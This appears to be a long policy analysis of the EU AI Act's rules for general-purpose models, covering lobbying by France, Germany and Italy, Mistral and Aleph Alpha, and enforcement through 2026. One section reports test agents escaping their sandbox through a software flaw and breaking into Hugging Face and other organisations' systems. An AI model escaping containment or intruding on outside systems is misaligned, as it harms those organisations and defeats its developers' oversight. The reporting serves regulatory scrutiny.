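Article 55 also does not require a developer to hire an outside auditor. The developer tests its own model, and the Commission can then ask for the results or demand access to run its own evaluation. Whether this oversight works depends heavily on how many capable testers the AI Office employs.

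### Codes of practice and fines

The three governments had wanted codes of conduct in place of legal duties. The final law imposed legal duties, but Articles 53 and 55 let a developer rely on a code of practice to show that it meets them until there is a European technical standard it can follow instead. A developer that declines to follow a code must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties.

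According to the Belgian note, industry would develop the codes with the participation of the member states, and civil society and academic researchers could also take part. The AI Office would organise the process and could formally approve a code. If a code proved inadequate, an implementing act could replace it with common rules. Hacker welcomed the arrangement because people who know the industry could fill in the details of a sometimes vague law.

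The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, the limit is 3%. For one with €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30% of turnover. So in theory a start-up faces a larger maximum fine relative to its size than Google does, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

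The governments got something like the observation period in their joint paper. The model rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could impose no fines for the first year. Its enforcement powers over developers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Unlike the period in the joint paper, this one had a fixed length, and fines became possible at its end without a new decision to introduce them.

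### The three texts compared

| | Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every foundation model, including open-source ones | Every foundation model, with no upper tier | Every general-purpose model, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Testing | All developers test for performance, safety and cybersecurity, and reduce risks | No duty to test; a model card could report test results | Evaluation, adversarial testing and risk reduction in the upper tier only |
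| Documentation | Technical documentation, instructions and an entry in an EU database | A model card | Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model; most open-source models exempt |
| Copyright | Summary of copyrighted training material, for generative models | Nothing | Copyright policy and public training summary, including for open-source models |
| External checks | Help from independent experts | A governance body "could" check model cards | AI Office can demand documents and access to the model; experts can raise alerts |
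| Sanctions | Fines under the Act's general rules | None at first; possible later for repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, after a year without any |

For most developers, the largest change from Article 28b concerns testing. Under Article 53, a company below the threshold must document any tests it has run, but it does not have to run any. Spain's draft of 28 November would have required every developer to evaluate its model, so negotiators dropped this duty in the last days of the talks.

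Environmental duties also shrank. Article 28b would have required developers to follow standards for saving energy, but the final law requires them only to provide information on energy consumption. Hacker called this a missed opportunity and assumed that negotiators had given up the energy-saving requirement to get a deal.

### How much training is 10^25 FLOP?

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

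compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token during training, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is about the size of the largest version of Llama 2, released by Meta in July 2023:

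6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a twelfth of the threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have needed to train a model of that size on nearly 24 trillion tokens. The model would still fall under the basic duties. Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, with possible exceptions on either side, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

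In December 2023, the threshold was far above the compute any European start-up had used to train a model. In July 2024, a few days before the Act entered into force, Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size reaches the threshold when trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. Epoch had little information from Mistral, so the estimate could be wrong by a good deal.

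Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, shows why a model's size alone does not settle the matter. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. In designs of this type, the model activates only part of its network at a time, and the active parameters determine most of the compute. It would cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13.

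Any further training after the main run also counts towards the total, because Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore mattered more to Mistral than it seemed to in 2023. Mistral Large 2 would have stayed well below the upper tier at the Council's figure of 10^26, but it probably brought the company into that tier, at the negotiators' figure of 10^25, within eight months of the deal. In hindsight, the start-up had some reason to worry about the lower threshold.

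### Did the three governments succeed?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in March 2024 that the French, German and Italian front had been "largely successful". It argued that the final deal had removed most of the binding obligations the Parliament wanted, leaving only transparency rules for ordinary models. It added that the stricter obligations applied to only one system, GPT-4.

Hacker had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in January. He said that the three governments' "Fundamentalopposition" had very probably failed ("sehr wahrscheinlich gescheitert"). He welcomed this because he thought the text, though far from perfect, was better overall than no law. He considered its rules for foundation models narrow and proportionate, and thought they addressed public safety.

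The two used different baselines. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the law with Article 28b, and it is right that most developers ended up with much lighter duties than that text proposed. It exaggerates a little, since the required copyright policy goes beyond transparency, and its claim about GPT-4 was doubtful. The Future Society had listed Inflection as another possible case in December 2023, and by the end of 2024 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) referred to "a handful of companies".

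Hacker compared the law with what the governments had asked for. By that comparison, the governments lost on their central demands, since the Act has binding rules, a second tier and fines. On copyright, even the Act's lightest duties go further than the joint paper, and the Commission can enforce them.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the governments' opposition, because the Parliament had given up uniform duties before they objected. A better baseline is Spain's plan of early November, just before the talks broke down. Its duties on documentation, copyright, systemic-risk assessment and adversarial testing are all in the final Act. The clearest differences are that the plan required audits of the most powerful models and had no open-source exemption.

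The opposition therefore seems to have won real but limited concessions, though these may have had other causes, since researchers and American companies had also lobbied for some of them. Hacker's reading fits the table better on the main question of whether EU law should put duties on model developers at all.

The two start-ups were satisfied with the result. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Le Monde that the Act in its final form was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha praised "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory, which reports these remarks, treats them as evidence that the lobbying worked. They are also evidence that a start-up could cope with binding duties, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to avoid in their joint paper. Mensch still said the law should not force him to reveal business secrets.

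Hacker thought compliance costs would not be a serious problem for start-ups that build advanced foundation models, since building them is so expensive anyway. He expected those costs to be a much greater obstacle for small firms that sell high-risk applications in fields such as medicine or education. France, Germany and Italy had largely overlooked this point, and had endorsed the use-based rules that would apply to those firms. Ommer was more worried about small companies in general, and feared they might end up needing more lawyers than developers.

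### Ratification

The December deal was provisional, and French president Emmanuel Macron criticised it almost immediately. In Toulouse on 11 December, he said Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, "but we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", the Financial Times reported. He noted that Britain would not have such rules on foundation models.

Negotiators spent January bringing the recitals into line with the articles. The resulting text leaked on 22 January, and on 26 January Belgium asked the ambassadors to endorse it. The Council would then approve the text if the Parliament adopted it unchanged.

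France, Germany and Italy still needed a fourth government to block the law, and Hacker told journalists on 25 January that Hungary was the most likely partner. He thought Germany would lose a great deal of political capital by allying with Hungary, and put the chance of adoption at 85%. He thought it more likely that France, and perhaps Germany, would ask for more time to improve the text, and quoted a Brussels saying that anyone who wants to adopt a law later doesn't want to adopt it at all. The European elections were close, so a delay might have prevented the law's adoption.

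Ommer doubted that they would try. He said that if the governments had wanted to stall until time ran out, they could have done so in December.

Germany gave way first. At the end of January, Volker Wissing, the digital affairs minister, announced that Germany would approve the text, saying it had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies. France held out until the day of the ambassadors' vote. Reuters, citing an unnamed EU diplomatic official, reported that France dropped its opposition after securing "strict conditions" on protecting business secrets and reducing paperwork for high-risk systems. The ambassadors were endorsing a text already agreed with the Parliament, so these conditions probably concerned how officials would apply the law.

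On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors approved the Act unanimously. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), a press release updated that day, carries the final compromise text. An international federation of authors' societies that republished it applauded the unanimous vote. Any of the 27 governments could vote for the law without liking it. Once Germany had agreed, France had little prospect of stopping the Act, and voting against it would only have isolated Paris.

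The Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Support had grown since June 2023, when 499 members voted in favour and 93 abstained. Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that many members praised what their negotiators had won in the last trilogue, which by the agency's count lasted 37 hours.

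Ministers gave the Council's final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), the bans apply from February 2025, the model rules from 2 August 2025, and most of the rest from a year later.

Developers whose models were already on the market before the model rules applied had until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Hacker criticised this as a favour to established companies, noting that product safety law normally requires existing products to comply as soon as new rules apply. The extra time benefited companies including OpenAI and Google, but also Mistral, whose Large 2 was on sale a year before the rules applied.

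### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

On 26 February 2024, between the ambassadors' vote and the Parliament's, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. On the same day Mistral released a new model, Mistral Large, without publishing its parameters.

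The news embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies. Mistral had presented itself as a champion of European independence and open models, and it was now selling a closed model through Microsoft, one of its largest American competitors. Microsoft's investment was small, about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round, and access to Microsoft's computers and customers was probably worth more.

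Some critics went further and accused Mistral of acting as a front for Microsoft during the negotiations. Green members of the European Parliament asked two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral to lobby in breach of transparency rules. The Commission also said it would look into the partnership under competition law, which was a separate question from whether any lobbying had been concealed.

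The best evidence for the charge is Bertuzzi's report that Mistral's lobbying overlapped with its talks with Microsoft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he also reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Microsoft also stood to gain from the joint paper, which would have spared its partner OpenAI the upper tier of rules.

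None of this shows that Microsoft asked or paid Mistral to lobby. Mistral had its own reasons, and it had made the same arguments in public since June 2023, soon after it was founded. American companies could have reduced their lobbying simply because a more sympathetic European company was making their case for free. Their lobbying did not stop altogether. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, was one of six industry organisations that wrote to the negotiators on 27 November.

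The overlap does establish that Mistral had a conflict of interest it had not disclosed to the public. It was negotiating with Microsoft while ministers in Paris and Berlin were weighing its claim about European independence. They might have made the same decision if they had known about the talks, but they would have had a reason to ask how independent Mistral would be.

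## The companies and the European rules, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the developers of the largest models. Mistral kept raising money, and two years later investors valued it at more than €21 billion. The rules that France, Germany and Italy had resisted applied to both companies from August 2025.

### Aleph Alpha gives up on frontier models

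Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business and did not justify the investment. The company turned to software that helps governments and businesses use AI.

The company's accounts support Andrulis's description of a commercial problem. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million in 2023. That year it met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times and announced investment of $500 million.

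The Act's duties on models began eleven months after Aleph Alpha changed course, so compliance costs cannot have caused the change. Some investors may have stayed away because they expected compliance to be expensive, but Mistral was raising large sums under the same law. The €15 million ceiling on fines was a more reasonable worry because it was more than fifteen times Aleph Alpha's revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

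Andrulis gave up the post of chief executive in 2025 and left the company in 2026.

### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses and governments, announced that they would merge. The German and Canadian governments supported the plan, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September and presented it at the ALL IN conference (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

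The combined company will keep the name Cohere and have head offices in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will focus on research. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, is to become Cohere's chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, who co-founded Aleph Alpha, is to become chief research officer.

dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* calls the deal a takeover of Aleph Alpha in all but name. The figures fit that description. Cohere reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, speaks for the combined business.

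The companies expected to complete the merger by the end of 2026 if regulators approved it. In October, Christian Müller of Schwarz Digits, part of the German retail group that owns Lidl, spoke of investing "following the strategic business combination", as though it had already happened. But on 26 November, dpa-AFX still described the merger only as agreed.

Schwarz Group is paying for much of this. It promised €500 million in structured financing in April, according to *Cohere*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. It then led the funding round that Cohere (2026) announced on 29 October. The round had a target of up to C$7 billion and an intended valuation of C$35.7 billion (about €23.9 billion), but only the first part had closed. Schwarz's cloud business, Stackit, will also supply computing capacity.

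Canada's government invested about €1 billion in the round. The German government plans to invest one euro, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, which draws on reporting by the magazine Spiegel. In return, it would get special rights and a commitment from Cohere to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. The digital affairs minister, Karsten Wildberger, was already exploring a larger stake. Parliamentary sources told Spiegel that the money could come from a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 budget, which earlier reports had linked to the uranium company Urenco.

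Wildberger said the merger would create a "globaler KI-Champion" (global AI champion). In 2023 the German government had tried to help Aleph Alpha by keeping obligations out of the AI Act. Lighter rules could not have guaranteed that the company would stay independent or keep its research in Heidelberg. Three years later, the government was negotiating directly to keep the research there.

### Mistral's money and customers

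Mistral raised €105 million in its first round in 2023. In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Marchandon.

Governments and armies became important customers for Mistral. The company partnered with the German defence company Helsing in February 2025, and the French armed forces ministry later signed a framework agreement for Mistral's technology. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany announced plans to use AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP in public administration. By then the German government was promoting Mistral as a supplier, and Aleph Alpha was no longer competing with it.

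Mistral still depends on American companies. In July 2026 it made an infrastructure deal with Microsoft, whose €15 million investment in it had embarrassed Mistral's defenders in 2024.

Mistral also remains much smaller than the American leaders. Its €3 billion round was worth about $3.5 billion, roughly a third of the $10 billion investment in OpenAI that had worried German officials in April 2023. The American companies have since had three years to raise and spend far more. Outside estimates also still put the training compute of Mistral's models below the level that Schwab and colleagues set for the frontier.

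Cohere's intended valuation is slightly higher than Mistral's, so Mistral is no longer clearly the most valuable of the companies selling an alternative to the large American companies.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms, requiring them to "assess" systemic risks, for example, without explaining how. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to fill in the details, after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, does not excuse a company from the law.

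The first two chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, developers fill in a standard form describing the model, its training and its energy use. Under the copyright chapter, they promise to respect websites' machine-readable refusals and not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It singles out four dangers, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory works through roughly these steps:

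1. It defines in advance which levels of each risk it will accept.
2. It tests the model and estimates the risk, taking its safeguards into account.
3. It brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.
4. It goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office.
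5. It keeps watching the model after release and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days.

The duty to stop that Schwab and colleagues found in the Code is in Step 4. But the company proposes its own acceptable level of risk, so how strict the rule is depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge that choice.

Step 3 brought back a form of the audits that negotiators had dropped from Spain's November 2023 plan. Mistral signed the Code in full. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused.

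Aleph Alpha signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright. It probably skipped the safety chapter because it had stopped building models of the size that chapter covers, not as a protest. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Mistral asks for a pause

A week before the Code appeared, Arthur Mensch had joined dozens of European executives in an open letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk uses, due a year later. The signatories said the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that a delay would give companies time to comply and legislators time to simplify them. ASML's chief executive also signed, two months before his company invested in Mistral.

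The Commission refused. Mistral then announced that it would sign the Code.

These two decisions are compatible, since a company may want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way of complying when it isn't. Mistral's signature is therefore good evidence that it could tolerate the duties, but does little to show that it welcomed them. The signature also marks a change from 2023, when the company's adviser Cédric O called the Parliament's version a de facto prohibition, although the duties Mistral accepted in 2025 were lighter for ordinary models than those of Article 28b.

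In April 2026 Mistral published a programme of 22 policy measures for governments. In its first year, the start-up had opposed one part of the AI Act, the rules on foundation models.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The executives eventually got about half of what they had asked for. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the duties for models.

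| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machines | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

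France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay of the high-risk rules at their Berlin summit on 18 November 2025. The Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day. It must have prepared the text well before then, so the summit cannot have produced it, but the two governments' views were already known in Brussels. The final delay was sixteen months for high-risk uses and twelve for products.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed hardest on industrial AI, which controls machines and factories. German manufacturers build it into products already subject to EU safety law, so they had more at stake in the rules on products than in those on chatbots.

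France and Germany had therefore reversed their earlier position. In the joint paper of 2023, they and Italy had welcomed rules on applications and rejected rules on the underlying technology. Two years later, France and Germany wanted the rules on applications postponed, while the rules on models took effect on schedule. Postponing the rules was a milder step than rejecting them, and there was a practical case for it because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Even so, the two governments' preference for rules on applications proved weaker than it had sounded in 2023.

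The new ban is closer to a limit on capabilities than most of the Act, since a company may not sell a system that produces such images even if it claims customers will use it responsibly. It still depends partly on context, because the same picture may be lawful if the subject consents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the model rules. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement.

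### The American access order

In June 2026 a US government order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models. Advocates of a European supplier could now cite a real case as evidence that a hospital or ministry outside the United States might lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, even if it had a contract, paid its bills and followed the rules.

For anyone who builds essential services on a foreign model, suddenly losing access is a more serious danger than those the German economy ministry listed in 2023. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said the most important task was to speed up work on European base models so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

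Cohere makes a similar case to customers. Gomez says nobody should have to choose between capable AI and control over their technology. In their joint release, the companies promise "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" (Cohere, 2026).

The order is a good reason to want a second supplier, but it does not show that a European supplier needs lighter rules. Virkkunen argued for both European models and strict enforcement in the same interview. A European model would not remove the dependence altogether, either. Nvidia is an investor in Cohere and makes the chips that most developers rely on, so an American order restricting chips could still affect a company with no American models.

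### The Commission's first requests

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers, evaluate their models and restrict access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days earlier, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They had to supervise companies with far more staff and much better knowledge of their own models.

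The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. His firm represents model developers in their dealings with the EU, so he saw this at first hand. He took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected developers to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative if they needed one, and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

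Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked about copyright, since many developers had published only thin summaries of their training data, or none.

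A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine for failing to answer.

Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv wrote in August that more than 30 had to explain their copyright compliance. In October, Virkkunen said about ten companies had been asked about safety and about twenty about copyright, which suggests that 30 was roughly the total for both topics. She told the news agency dpa that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

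Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Mistral Large 2 probably belongs in the upper tier, so the company has some reason to expect questions. It has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance, but it gets no extra time for the newer Mistral Large 3.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That overstates the law, because the commitment to outside testing comes from the voluntary Code. A company that has signed the Code would find it hard to object to such testing, but one that hasn't could argue that its own tests were good enough.

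### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

The first serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes how an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that stored program packages. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers.

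Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments should have been sealed, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points.

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

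It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents, which is the central question in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts quoted in the coverage thought the exemption covered the incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official quoted by Euronews took the opposite view, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and this affects the EU market.

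Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it covers systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. But that duty applies to companies with a model on the market, and the exemption for research would mean little if it ended whenever an experiment went wrong. A court may have to decide how the duty and the exemption fit together.

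The kind of law the three governments wanted in 2023 would have given the Commission even less basis to act. In their joint paper, they argued that the risk lay in how AI was applied, but in this case a developer was testing its own models, with no customer or product involved. Any sanctions under their proposal would have been for faulty model cards rather than a break-in.

In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone under the model rules. Proceedings would be politically risky because President Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

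## The three governments in international forums, 2023 to 2026

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on foundation models in Brussels in November 2023. Yet between that autumn and the end of 2026, at least one of them supported each of the main international texts on the safety of advanced AI. Most of these texts are not binding, so governments risked little by signing them. They still show what each government was willing to say about limits on AI when its own companies had little to lose.

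In the table, "not listed" means only that the published signatories did not include the government. It does not mean that the government refused.

| Text | Type | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political statement | Signed | Signed | Signed |
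| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Treaty | Through the EU | Through the EU | Through the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Promise to work on risk thresholds | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Political statement | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Political statement | Not listed at launch | Signed | Not listed at launch |
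| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary commitments by states and companies | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |

### Hiroshima and Bletchley, autumn 2023

France, Germany and Italy are all members of the G7. On 30 October 2023, the day their economy ministers met in Rome, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks that Japan had started as that year's G7 chair.

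The code has eleven points. Under it, developers should test their systems before and after release, using independent testers as well as their own staff. They should report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, protect the models against theft and help people to recognise AI-generated content. The risks they should look for include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

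The G7 leaders added that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. This is close to a limit on capabilities, because it applies to development as well as use. But the leaders did not define what counts as a substantial risk, and the code was voluntary.

The joint paper of 18 November cited the Hiroshima principles but proposed making only model cards compulsory. The three governments were therefore not prepared to require all the testing they had endorsed as a voluntary practice in October.

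The Bletchley Declaration is harder to reconcile with the joint paper. At a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm "stemming from the most significant capabilities of these AI models". Seventeen days later, the three governments wrote in the joint paper that the inherent risks lay in the applications of AI. Different ministries may have handled the two texts, and the declaration was easier to sign because it had no legal consequences. Even so, the governments could not later claim that they had not been warned about dangers in the models themselves.

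The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. France, Germany and Italy were among the 30 countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel. When Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, the group had the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, develop a standard form on which companies could report how they followed the Hiroshima code. The OECD launched the form in February 2025, and reporting is voluntary.

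### The Council of Europe convention, 2024

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. On 17 May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must make sure that their own use of AI, and its use by companies acting on their behalf, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Each state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly to all other private companies or address the risks through other appropriate measures. The United States had pushed for this flexibility. Human rights campaigners objected that a state could use it to ask very little of its technology companies.

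The convention does not limit AI capabilities. Its strictest clause requires each state to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses. Research and development are mostly outside its scope, and so is national security.

The European Commission negotiated for the EU, which signed the convention on 5 September 2024. France, Germany and Italy did not sign separately, so it is hard to tell from the convention what each of them wanted. They also had less reason than the United States to care about the exemption for companies, because the AI Act already applied to companies in the EU whatever the convention required.

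### Seoul, May 2024

The three governments came closest to accepting capability limits at the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, in the same week that EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval. Ministers from 27 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, agreed with the EU to work out thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.)

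The ministers said a model could pose such risks if, for example, it could give real help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

Such thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The three governments accepted a premise they had rejected in the joint paper six months earlier when they agreed to work on these thresholds. However, they did not promise to forbid anything above a threshold, and they left the first steps mainly to companies.

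Sixteen companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Mistral was one of them, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Cohere. Aleph Alpha was not. Each company promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training as well as before release;
- set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable, taking account of its home government's views where appropriate;
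- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the summit in France.

Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold. This wording was stricter than anything in the Parliament's Article 28b, which Mistral had opposed. But under this promise each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could fine it for ignoring them.

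Mistral did not publish a framework before the French summit in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies that year. The comparison included Cohere's policy but not Mistral's, so a company much smaller than Google was able to publish one.

When Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice later in 2025, it took on a similar duty to write a framework. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may therefore have written a framework without publishing it, although the Seoul commitment was to publish one.

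### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French organisers widened the agenda from safety, the focus at Bletchley, to five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

About sixty countries, including France, Germany, Italy and China, signed the final statement. They supported AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and mentioned the earlier commitments from Seoul. They did not adopt the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

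The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security.

At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it from foreign investors such as the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Macron also said that Europe had to simplify its rules and "resynchronise" with the rest of the world.

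Macron extended the joint paper's complaint about administrative burdens to European technology rules in general. He did not propose withdrawing the AI Act's duties on models, which were due to apply six months later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to pay more attention to the security risks of fast-improving models. Bengio made a similar complaint. The organisers argued that the earlier summits had been too narrow, and that most countries wanted to discuss jobs, energy and access to AI as well as extreme risks. That is a good reason for a broad agenda, but it does not explain why the agenda left out the thresholds, the one concrete task remaining from Seoul.

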